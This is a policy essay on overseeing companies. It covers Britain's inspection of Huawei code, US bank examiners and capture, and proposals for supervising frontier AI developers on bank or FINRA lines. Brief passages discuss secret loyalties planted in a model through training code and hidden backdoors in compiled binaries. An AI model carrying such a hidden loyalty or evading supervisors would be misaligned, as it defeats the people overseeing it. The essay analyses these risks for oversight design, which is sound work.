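The centre had 22 staff in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2020. Staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances and could therefore block an appointment. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*.

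The centre's staff were still Huawei employees. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies for Parliament, called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to employ them instead. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected that idea because Huawei's own employees could get full access to its code and engineers, while outsiders would be hindered by Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

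The committee was worried about the inspectors' incentives and the adviser about their access, and both concerns seem valid. The government compromised by leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll but reducing Huawei's control over them. GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, a stronger role than the Pentagon has in finding directors for foreign-owned contractors. The centre's first managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ. When he was due to retire, two GCHQ officials and a Huawei executive interviewed candidates and chose a security expert who had worked at Microsoft, and Huawei then ratified the choice.

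### The Oversight Board and the yearly audit

The adviser also recommended an Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014. Its chair was a senior GCHQ official who later headed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from Huawei, government departments and network operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

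Each year the board reported to the National Security Adviser, who shared its conclusions with ministers and the parliamentary committee. All its members, including Huawei's representatives, approved the published reports of 2018 to 2021, which makes the reports' severe criticism of the company more credible.

The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while the British side protected its networks. It did this in 2019, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

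The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, using staff with security clearances. The auditors looked for ways Huawei could influence the centre, including through budgets, hiring, the testing schedule and the handling of reports. GCHQ or the NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence separately. Ernst & Young didn't examine who could enter the building or its computer systems, which seems a significant omission for a centre that kept lists of unrepaired flaws.

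The auditors never reported a major concern, but they found lapses. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes how Huawei's British managers had set the inspectors' bonuses and told the centre's management only afterwards. In 2019 three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC and the operators had formally received them.

The letter that gave the managing director authority over money and hiring expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* adds that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to test. The board found no harm to the centre's independence that year, but the late letter shows that this independence depended on regular renewals by the company the centre was inspecting.

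### Why reading the code was not enough

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which machines can run but people find much harder to understand. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China.

Suppose the source code for a router contains the instruction "let the user in if the password is correct." The binary installed in the network might also contain "or if the password is *bluebird*." An inspector could read every line of the source code without finding the second password.

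The obvious check is to compile the source code in Banbury and compare the result with the binary in the network. This works if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same code and tools always produce the same binary. Any difference is then a reason for suspicion. But if the build isn't repeatable, honest binaries will differ too. The inspectors might find 500 differences, of which 499 come from a newer compiler or old files left on the build machine, and one is the second password. They would have to explain all 500 to be sure. (AI developers face an equivalent problem in showing that a given set of model weights came from the training code and data that an inspector has seen.)

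The centre first tried this comparison in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all of it, and it appears to have done so since 2017. While the inspectors were still working with incomplete code, the board assured the National Security Adviser in its 2015 report and its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", which with hindsight was too confident.

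Once the centre had complete code, it found that Huawei's builds weren't repeatable. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. Huawei and the centre worked on repeatable builds for four products and had one by mid-2018. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

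By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was matching the code through a special project for Britain. The match should have been a routine result of good engineering. Even if the match were perfect, the code the inspectors had read could still be insecure.

### What the inspectors found

From 2018 the board's conclusions were much less reassuring.

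| Report | Products evaluated in the previous year | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Only limited assurance that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks |
| 2019 | 39 | Limited assurance, with no material progress by Huawei |
| 2020 | 42 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Progress on individual faults, but no overall improvement in quality |

The pandemic disrupted testing in 2020, which explains the lower number in the last row.

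The 2018 report gave limited assurance because the inspectors couldn't trace most binaries back to the code they had read. The board was also concerned that Huawei's products relied on outside software, including an old operating system, that would lose normal support before the products reached the end of their lives.

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In 2018, the centre told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security component, in four different versions. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in the others. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws,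 some dating back to 2006.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but wanted a detailed plan, and the NCSC had still not seen a credible one by the 2020 report. In 2019 the centre found critical user-facing flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei patched them, but in doing so added a command that could turn off other protections. The NCSC knew of no one who had exploited the flaws in Britain.

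The NCSC saw these discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. That is fair about finding flaws, but the centre had much less success in changing how Huawei wrote software. British officials had first demanded better control of code and build tools in 2010. When the centre reported many of the same problems in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings. Huawei did get better at repairs, and in 2020 it fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported.

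### Mistake or sabotage

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The National Security Adviser had likewise concluded in 2013 that the flaws found up to then could be explained as genuine design weaknesses or coding errors. But most flaws that could be mistakes could also be deliberate. For example, if a program fails to check the length of a message before copying it, an attacker may be able to take over the machine, and the code looks the same whether a programmer forgot the check or left it out on purpose.

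One discovery in the base station software shows how hard it is to judge intent. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safer functions for copying data in place of certain unsafe ones. The inspectors found lines that redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. Anyone who saw the safe name elsewhere in the code might assume the code was safe. According to the Oversight Board, some developers may have been "actively working to hide bad coding practice". They may only have wanted to get old code past the company's rules, but a saboteur could have written the same lines.

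To tell whether a flaw was deliberate, investigators would need to know who wrote the code, when, and what that person knew. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace its binaries back to the source code and the people who wrote it, but Huawei's records were too poor for that. A single planted flaw would also not stand out among several hundred accidental ones, and a hostile government might not need to plant any if it could find the accidental ones first.

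The NCSC's judgment seems reasonable, because so many basic errors in so many products suggest carelessness, but it wasn't proof. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. So Britain also relied on the design of its networks, which limited what Huawei's equipment could reach and helped operators notice attacks.

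### The 2020 decision and the centre's later fate

In January 2020 the British government set conditions for using equipment from high-risk suppliers. For Huawei, one condition was that the centre continue its work, which the NCSC considered a "fundamental component" of Britain's arrangements with the company. In May the United States tightened its export rules against Huawei. On July 14 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* notes that operators could keep using the equipment in the meantime.

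According to the Oversight Board, the NCSC changed its advice because the American rules threatened its ability, and the centre's, to provide enough assurance about some products. The centre's findings were not the immediate cause. The board had been giving only limited assurance since 2018, yet the government was still willing to allow Huawei equipment in January 2020. The board also had no input into that year's decisions.

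But the findings probably mattered indirectly. The inspectors could give even limited assurance only because they knew the defects in Huawei's existing products fairly well. Huawei was now replacing American components, so the inspectors would have to start again on much of the hardware, and the company's record gave them little reason to trust the new designs.

Huawei generally accepted the criticism in public. In 2018 it acknowledged "some areas for improvement in our engineering processes", according to ITPro's *UK gov*. After the 2020 report it called for all suppliers to face an equally robust evaluation, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. This was reasonable, because the NCSC had agreed such an arrangement only with Huawei, so outsiders can't tell how its competitors' code would have fared. Still, the comparison wouldn't excuse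 Huawei for breaking its own coding rules.

The centre also had trouble obtaining some testing tools because of American sanctions, as it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on a US trade blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. The board expected operators to submit far fewer new products for testing.

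The government appears to have published no annual report on the centre since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that attributes the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the department now responsible did not comment and that the centre's work in Banbury was continuing. Huawei had promised that from December 2020 inspectors would be able to match the code for every network product it sold in Britain, but without the reports the public can't tell whether it kept that promise.

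## Bank examiners, and proposals to supervise AI companies the same way

The inspectors in Banbury documented Huawei's faults for years but could not make the company fix them. American bank examiners have more power. They work inside the largest banks, decide what to look into, and can start a process that ends in fines or limits on a bank's growth. Legal scholars call this combination of inside information and discretion "supervision". Several proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers are modeled on it, while others are modeled on the private body that polices American stockbrokers.

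### How examiners watch a large bank

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the rest. A bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract ordinary customers, so it can't opt out of supervision. The OCC pays its examiners from fees it charges the banks.

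The largest banks are examined continuously, and the OCC permanently stations staff in their offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies, and each team worked only on that company. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business and risks, and teams spend most of their time reading them. The agencies also examine subjects such as capital and loan quality over a cycle of 12 or 18 months, as GAO (2019) explains.

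Examiners can ask for almost any internal document, sit in on meetings and question staff at every level. Bank employees may not discuss business on personal email or messaging services, because supervisors might later need the records, though they can still talk privately in person. Examiners mostly check whether a bank has good methods for controlling its risks, and leave business decisions to its managers. They look at the underlying data when the question is important enough or the bank's account seems doubtful.

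Examiners typically report a problem as a "matter requiring attention", a private written instruction to fix it. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. If the bank doesn't improve, the agency can negotiate a private agreement, issue a public order, impose a fine or restrict the bank's business. Ratings and most findings stay confidential, partly to encourage frankness and partly because news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank, so the public usually learns how well examiners did their job only after something has gone badly wrong.

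### Wells Fargo's false accounts

For years, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts and credit cards that customers hadn't asked for, because they couldn't otherwise meet their sales quotas. The bank eventually estimated that as many as 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorized.

The OCC had examiners at the bank throughout. In April 2017 it published a review of its own work, which found that by January 2010 the examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. They raised the complaints with the head of the retail bank, who replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The reviewers found no record that the examiners had checked this answer or looked for the cause of the complaints.

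Outsiders then did much to expose the problem. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure on employees in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. The OCC issued its main findings on sales practices that year. In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city.

The OCC concluded in its review that its own supervision had been untimely and ineffective. The examiners had accepted a plausible explanation from a bank they thought well run, much as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had accepted one for the rust. The problem may also have looked minor because the first refunds of wrongly charged fees came to a few million dollars, at a bank that earned more than $20 billion a year.

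Regulators had strong tools once they did act. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and kept that limit until June 2025. The limit hurt the bank without interrupting service to customers, so regulators could use it against a company too important to close.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

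Silicon Valley Bank's examiners at the Federal Reserve had noticed most of the bank's problems. In April 2023, a review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, set out the sequence of events.

| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noted weak management of interest rate risk but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on the bank's planning for a sudden loss of cash |
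| May 2022 | Found oversight by the board and risk managers ineffective |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating and began preparing an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on interest rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open, and no finished agreement, when the bank failed |

Silicon Valley Bank never had one of the large teams that watched the eight biggest firms. In 2021 it outgrew the program for regional banks, and a new team had to get to know it as its problems were building up. Supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Barr blamed this partly on a change of policy under his predecessor, but several of the delays came after he took office in July 2022.

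More information probably would not have saved the bank. Examiners' ratings are generally a good guide to which banks will fail within a year. GAO found that before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, supervisors had also identified risks at large banks but didn't always act on them. The bank failed sixteen months after the November 2021 findings, and an AI company can deploy at least one new generation of models in that time.

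### Capture, and what rotation does about it

One explanation for such hesitation is capture. Money can cause it, most obviously when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at a bank. Culture can also cause it, when examiners who spend every day with clever and prestigious bankers come to see the world as the bankers do. These examiners may be entirely honest, so rules against bribery and conflicts of interest won't help.

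Supervision is more vulnerable to industry capture than regulation by fixed rules is, because examiners choose what to pursue and how severely to treat it, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from questioning those choices. An industry can also shape a regulator before it exists, by influencing the law that creates it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, warn that AI companies already have extensive influence over discussions of how to regulate them.

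GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined how well the OCC guards against capture. The OCC had formally declared capture a risk for the whole agency. It moved lead examiners to a different bank every five years (the NRC allows seven), had other staff review findings before they became final, and checked employees' financial disclosures.

But GAO (2019) noted in a summary that the OCC didn't require examiners or their managers to record key discussions with bankers, even though these discussions could decide whether the agency acted. Examination teams also had to delete drafts of important documents, so nobody could later see whether a manager had softened a finding. The OCC had no policy of checking data that might reveal conflicts of interest when it picked a team to examine a bank. GAO made nine recommendations.

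These weaknesses would make it hard for an investigator to find out whether anyone at the OCC was captured, though they don't prove that anyone was. GAO had similar trouble when it tried to learn why the NRC had dropped its shutdown order for Davis-Besse.

Examiners' managers can also soften findings. In GAO's later work on the FDIC, several examiners said that managers had overruled their assessments without consulting the team or giving adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The FDIC rotated its lead examiners but not the case managers who oversaw continuous examinations, and GAO urged it to rotate them too.

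Some good evidence supports rotation, though the clearest comes from loan officers rather than bank examiners. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied loan officers at a commercial bank who had to report on their own borrowers. Officers tended to hide bad news that reflected on their judgment. When they knew a colleague would soon take over the borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because having a successor expose a problem hurts a career more than reporting it oneself. Bank examiners may well react the same way, since they too can be embarrassed by a problem they missed.

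State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners, and banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge. These differences reflect a stricter agency rather than a new examiner, so they support having two independent overseers more than they support rotating individual examiners.

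A more drastic remedy is to take examiners out of the bank. The OCC had planned to do this at the largest banks, but Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

### Bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

The OCC still treats its biggest banks separately. In October 2025 it gave "large and global" institutions their own unit, whose head reports directly to the comptroller (OCC, 2025). But it has narrowed what examiners pursue. Its revised enforcement policy emphasizes "material financial risks" and limits corrective action to what is essential for fixing specific deficiencies (Compliance Alliance, in *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*). In April 2026 it announced a rule that forbids regulators to base action on "reputation risk", the danger that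 bad publicity will hurt a bank (OCC, 2026).

These changes address a valid complaint that examiners with vague standards can treat similar banks differently. But had they been in force in 2010, they might have made it easier to ignore the false accounts at Wells Fargo, which then looked like a matter of conduct and reputation with little money at stake. The policy still covers compliance with the law, though, so a determined examiner could have acted.

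The agencies have lost experienced people. In a 2026 survey, 35% of bank leaders said their latest examiner was less experienced than in previous years, as did 42% of those at FDIC-supervised banks. *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) links this to downsizing and turnover. The complaints come largely from smaller banks and may not apply to the permanent teams at the biggest ones.

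### Wills's proposal for AI companies

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills proposes giving AI supervisors the powers of bank examiners. A law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. This would give the government much more leverage than a defense contract does, because a frontier developer can't do its main business without training models above that limit.

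Companies would send supervisors regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees. They would therefore learn about models a company uses only internally and new capabilities it has not announced.

Wills would give supervisors wide discretion. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Suppose minutes of an internal meeting showed that a company's safety staff wanted another month to test a new research model, and that managers had overruled them. A supervisor could ask why, read the test results and decide whether to hold back the model, while a regulator with only fixed rules might have none that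 applied.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work and the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets this test because nobody can write good detailed rules for a technology that changes so fast.

Even honest examiners can judge the same bank differently. *Noisy Experts* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that American banks' safety ratings depend significantly on which examiner assigns them, after accounting for the bank's condition. Bank examiners have had generations to develop common standards, and AI supervisors would start with almost none. A company could fairly complain that its launch was delayed because of which supervisor reviewed it. Written reasons, a second reviewer and a right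 of appeal would reduce the problem but slow decisions somewhat.

Wills also expects the government to struggle to hire people who understand the technology as well as the companies do. He answers that public service offers a chance to make important decisions and affect the world. This will persuade some people, but the theory of capture applies directly to a supervisor who could earn many times as much at the company they supervise. Making former supervisors wait several years before joining a company would help, but it would also put off some applicants.

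### Bennett on dedicated, continuous supervision

Michael Bennett builds on Wills's work and argues that supervision of AI companies should be continuous, with information arriving all the time and not only when a company releases a product. It should also be dedicated, with a team that gets to know a single company well.

Only banking and nuclear power have this kind of oversight in full, and Bennett thinks AI resembles them in the relevant ways. Companies can learn to pass predictable tests without becoming safer, but that is harder when a supervisor may ask for anything. The companies and their technology are too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand. Danger can also build up quickly between releases, especially when a company uses its best models to develop the next ones. Dedicated teams are expensive, but the stakes are high and Bennett counts only three to six American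 companies at the frontier, fewer than the eight banks that had full Federal Reserve teams.

Supervisors would want whatever evidence a company's safety staff rely on. This could include logs of what models produce, the reasoning that models write before they answer, versions of the models without the usual refusals, and sometimes the weights or training data. Software could check some of this continuously. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American stockbrokers, already uses algorithms to search trade reports for signs of manipulation.

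Bennett sees little need for supervisors to work permanently at the companies. Nuclear inspectors have physical equipment to look at, but almost everything in finance can be sent over a network, and British regulators generally don't station staff at banks. But he thinks detailed examinations of a model's internals should take place at the company's offices, because giving supervisors their own copy of the weights would create another target for thieves. This seems a good way to protect the weights, though supervisors would still leave with other secrets in their memories and notes.

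American bank examiners who work on site give ratings that depart further from a statistical model's predictions, which suggests they learn something that isn't in the numbers. The extra departure is only about 12% of the average, however, and is concentrated among privately held banks. Working on site makes little difference at banks with publicly traded shares, where markets already reveal a lot.

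For ordinary safety problems, then, Bennett is probably right that good data access matters more than having inspectors on site. That argument is weaker for an insider power grab. Investors may notice a bank's bad loans, but an AI company's share price would not reveal a secret loyalty, so even a listed AI company would resemble the private banks in this respect. Employees with doubts might also find it easier to talk to an inspector they see every day.

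Bennett didn't design his model for that threat. He considers concentration of power a problem for legislators more than supervisors, and he expects supervisors to have little interest in training algorithms, which companies guard closely. But someone might insert a secret loyalty through the training code, which Forethought wants auditors to see. A team that followed Bennett's list could examine a company thoroughly without looking at that code.

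Supervisors would also lack agreed measures of safety. A bank examiner can calculate how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day, and the NRC can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core, but nobody has an accepted equivalent for AI. Bennett argues that this favors supervision, since legislators can't write precise rules about something they can't measure. But it makes a supervisor's decisions harder to defend. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had decades of established measures and still felt they needed more evidence. An official who wants to delay a profitable model because of a disputed test will face much more pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

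### The case for a FINRA for AI

FINRA is a different model of oversight. It is a private body, funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that writes and enforces rules for brokers. Brokers must obey it but can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to the courts.

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Independent technical experts would review models and work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Industry would provide most of the money. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Constantin's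 *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the fullest design, which covers much more than testing before release. The proposed body's staff would audit a developer's choice of data, its training and its monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. Each developer would name safety officers, who might need a license from the body and would have a direct line to its board. Their professional standing wouldn't depend entirely on their employer, unlike that of security officers at defense contractors.

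The best argument for this model may be that a private body could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas puts the cost of one at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold it. A private body could also write rules faster than an agency can. If it failed to write a rule its government supervisor had requested, the supervisor could impose one.

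Thomas's other main argument is that a private nonprofit would be more independent of the president than a government regulator. In June 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss the heads of nearly every independent agency. A government AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House, however carefully Congress designed it. Only the nonprofit's board could remove a director, and directors' terms would last longer than four years.

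This protection is limited because American courts require the government to approve a private regulator's rules, and some have suggested that the government must also be able to edit them. An administration could use that power to block or change rules it disliked. Thomas would restrict the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and allow appeals to the courts. These safeguards would make interference harder to hide but wouldn't rule it out.

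The board must also be independent of the companies. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas likewise wants a majority from outside the industry. But each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas hopes this will produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block anyone it expected to be difficult.

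Other critics object to companies paying for their own oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. They want industry to pay for shared testing tools and outside funders to pay for defining what counts as safe. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would accept a self-regulatory body as part of a public system but not as a substitute for it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

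Thomas replies that each company will want the body to be strict with its rivals. This is plausible, and the rivalry could be especially useful against a power grab, since the other developers would have a strong reason to stop one company from taking over the country. It would help less if all the companies wanted the same rule weakened.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and that some of its findings might themselves be military secrets. They suggest deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. They also accept that there is no settled science for testing frontier models, so they advise certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and saying openly that early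 judgments are provisional.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an even more private system, in which several government-authorized bodies would compete to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary and would protect companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would be choosing and paying their overseers. It prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk. An executive plotting to take power would presumably decline to join Ball's program or choose the certifier least likely to investigate, so compulsory membership seems essential for guarding against such a plot.

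### Where the FINRA plan stands

The White House considered the idea in the summer of 2026. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the president's chief of staff was reviewing a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

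On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis took this statement as a reason to keep federal officials out of designing AI oversight, and proposed an independent board to write standards and a corps of auditors to check compliance, as in accounting.

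The administration has since chosen voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the end of September the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31.

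As of early December 2026, no FINRA-style body for AI appears to be operating. The companies could set one up themselves, and Thomas thinks the president could use existing emergency production powers to shield it from antitrust law. But only Congress could make membership compulsory and give the body's rules the force of law.

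## When clearances and oversight powers become political leverage

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can grow too sympathetic to the companies they watch. The opposite danger is that officials will use oversight powers to punish a firm they dislike or to steer one they need. Since 2025 the US government has applied clearance rules, a shareholder's veto, procurement law and export controls to individual firms, and in several cases the firm or a judge concluded that the motive was political. Over the same period the president gained much more control over regulators that Congress had meant to be independent of the White House.

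### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks against hackers. President Trump fired him in November 2020 after Krebs refused to endorse Trump's false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. By April 2025 Krebs was chief intelligence and public policy officer of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

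In a White House memorandum of April 9, 2025, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to review his conduct in government. He also told them to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. He relied on the president's authority over access to classified information, and presented the action as a defense of free speech against officials who he said had censored Americans. The accusations concerned Krebs's time in government, and there is no public sign that SentinelOne's employees had mishandled secrets.

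SentinelOne replied that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with a review, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. The company doesn't appear to have sued. The rest of the industry stayed mostly quiet, as Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) describes.

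The order probably did SentinelOne little harm, but it would have significantly harmed a company with hundreds of cleared engineers. Suspending the senior manager's clearance would do even more damage, because it would put the company's own clearance at risk.

A lawsuit might not have helped. The Supreme Court decided in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch. *Lee v. Garland* involved an FBI employee who lost his clearance and then his job. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many of the most important cases against the federal government, held that *Egan* rules out even constitutional challenges, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains.

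### The orders against law firms

In his 2025 orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, Trump told agencies to suspend the clearances of the firms' staff and cancel contracts as far as the law allowed. The orders also threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The threat to clients was especially serious because a company that depends on government work could protect itself by hiring different lawyers.

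The government has defended the orders partly as a response to racial discrimination by the firms and partly as an exercise of the president's control over clearances. The firms say Trump was retaliating against them for their clients and opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) quotes WilmerHale's lawyer, Paul Clement, calling the order against the firm "draconian".

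All four firms sued, and four federal judges struck the orders down. Judge John Bates wrote that the order before him was meant to discourage legal work the administration disliked, thereby protecting the executive branch from judicial checks. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeal, then reversed that decision within 24 hours.

At the hearing on May 14, a government lawyer argued that judges can't review a decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* lists the examples discussed, which included race, religion and a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. Observers thought the clearance suspensions had a slightly better chance of surviving than the rest of the orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. The court doesn't appear to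 have ruled yet. If it accepts the government's argument, a contractor whose staff lose their clearances for political reasons may be unable to challenge the decision in court.

### The golden share in US Steel

The government has also gained a say in a private company by setting conditions on its sale. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023, but the Biden administration blocked the deal on national security grounds. Trump allowed it in June 2025, after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a "golden share".

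The share pays no dividends and the government can't sell it. It is valuable because US Steel needs the consent of the president, or someone the president designates, to do nearly a dozen things, The Spokesman-Review reported. Holland and Alper and the law firm Cravath reported several examples given by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Without consent, the company can't relocate its headquarters, reduce or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close plants before certain dates. The government may also appoint one independent director.

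Nippon Steel wanted these powers to expire after three or four years, but Lutnick's team insisted that they last forever. They belong to Trump by name while he is president and pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments under his successors, according to AP's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout*. In a letter of November 20, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share himself and assigned a Commerce Department official to monitor the company. His stated reason was that American national security depends on US Steel's plants continuing to operate.

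Under a proxy board, private citizens control the company instead of its foreign owner, and their special duties concern only classified and export-controlled work. The golden share leaves Nippon Steel in control but lets a politician veto ordinary commercial decisions. A president who wanted votes in a steel town could refuse to let its mill close, whatever the effect on national security.

Some voters would consider that a good use of the power. The companies agreed to it, but Nippon Steel was in a weak position to object because it needed the president's approval to complete the purchase. No court appears to have reviewed the arrangement, and the terms made public include no test of when a refusal would be improper.

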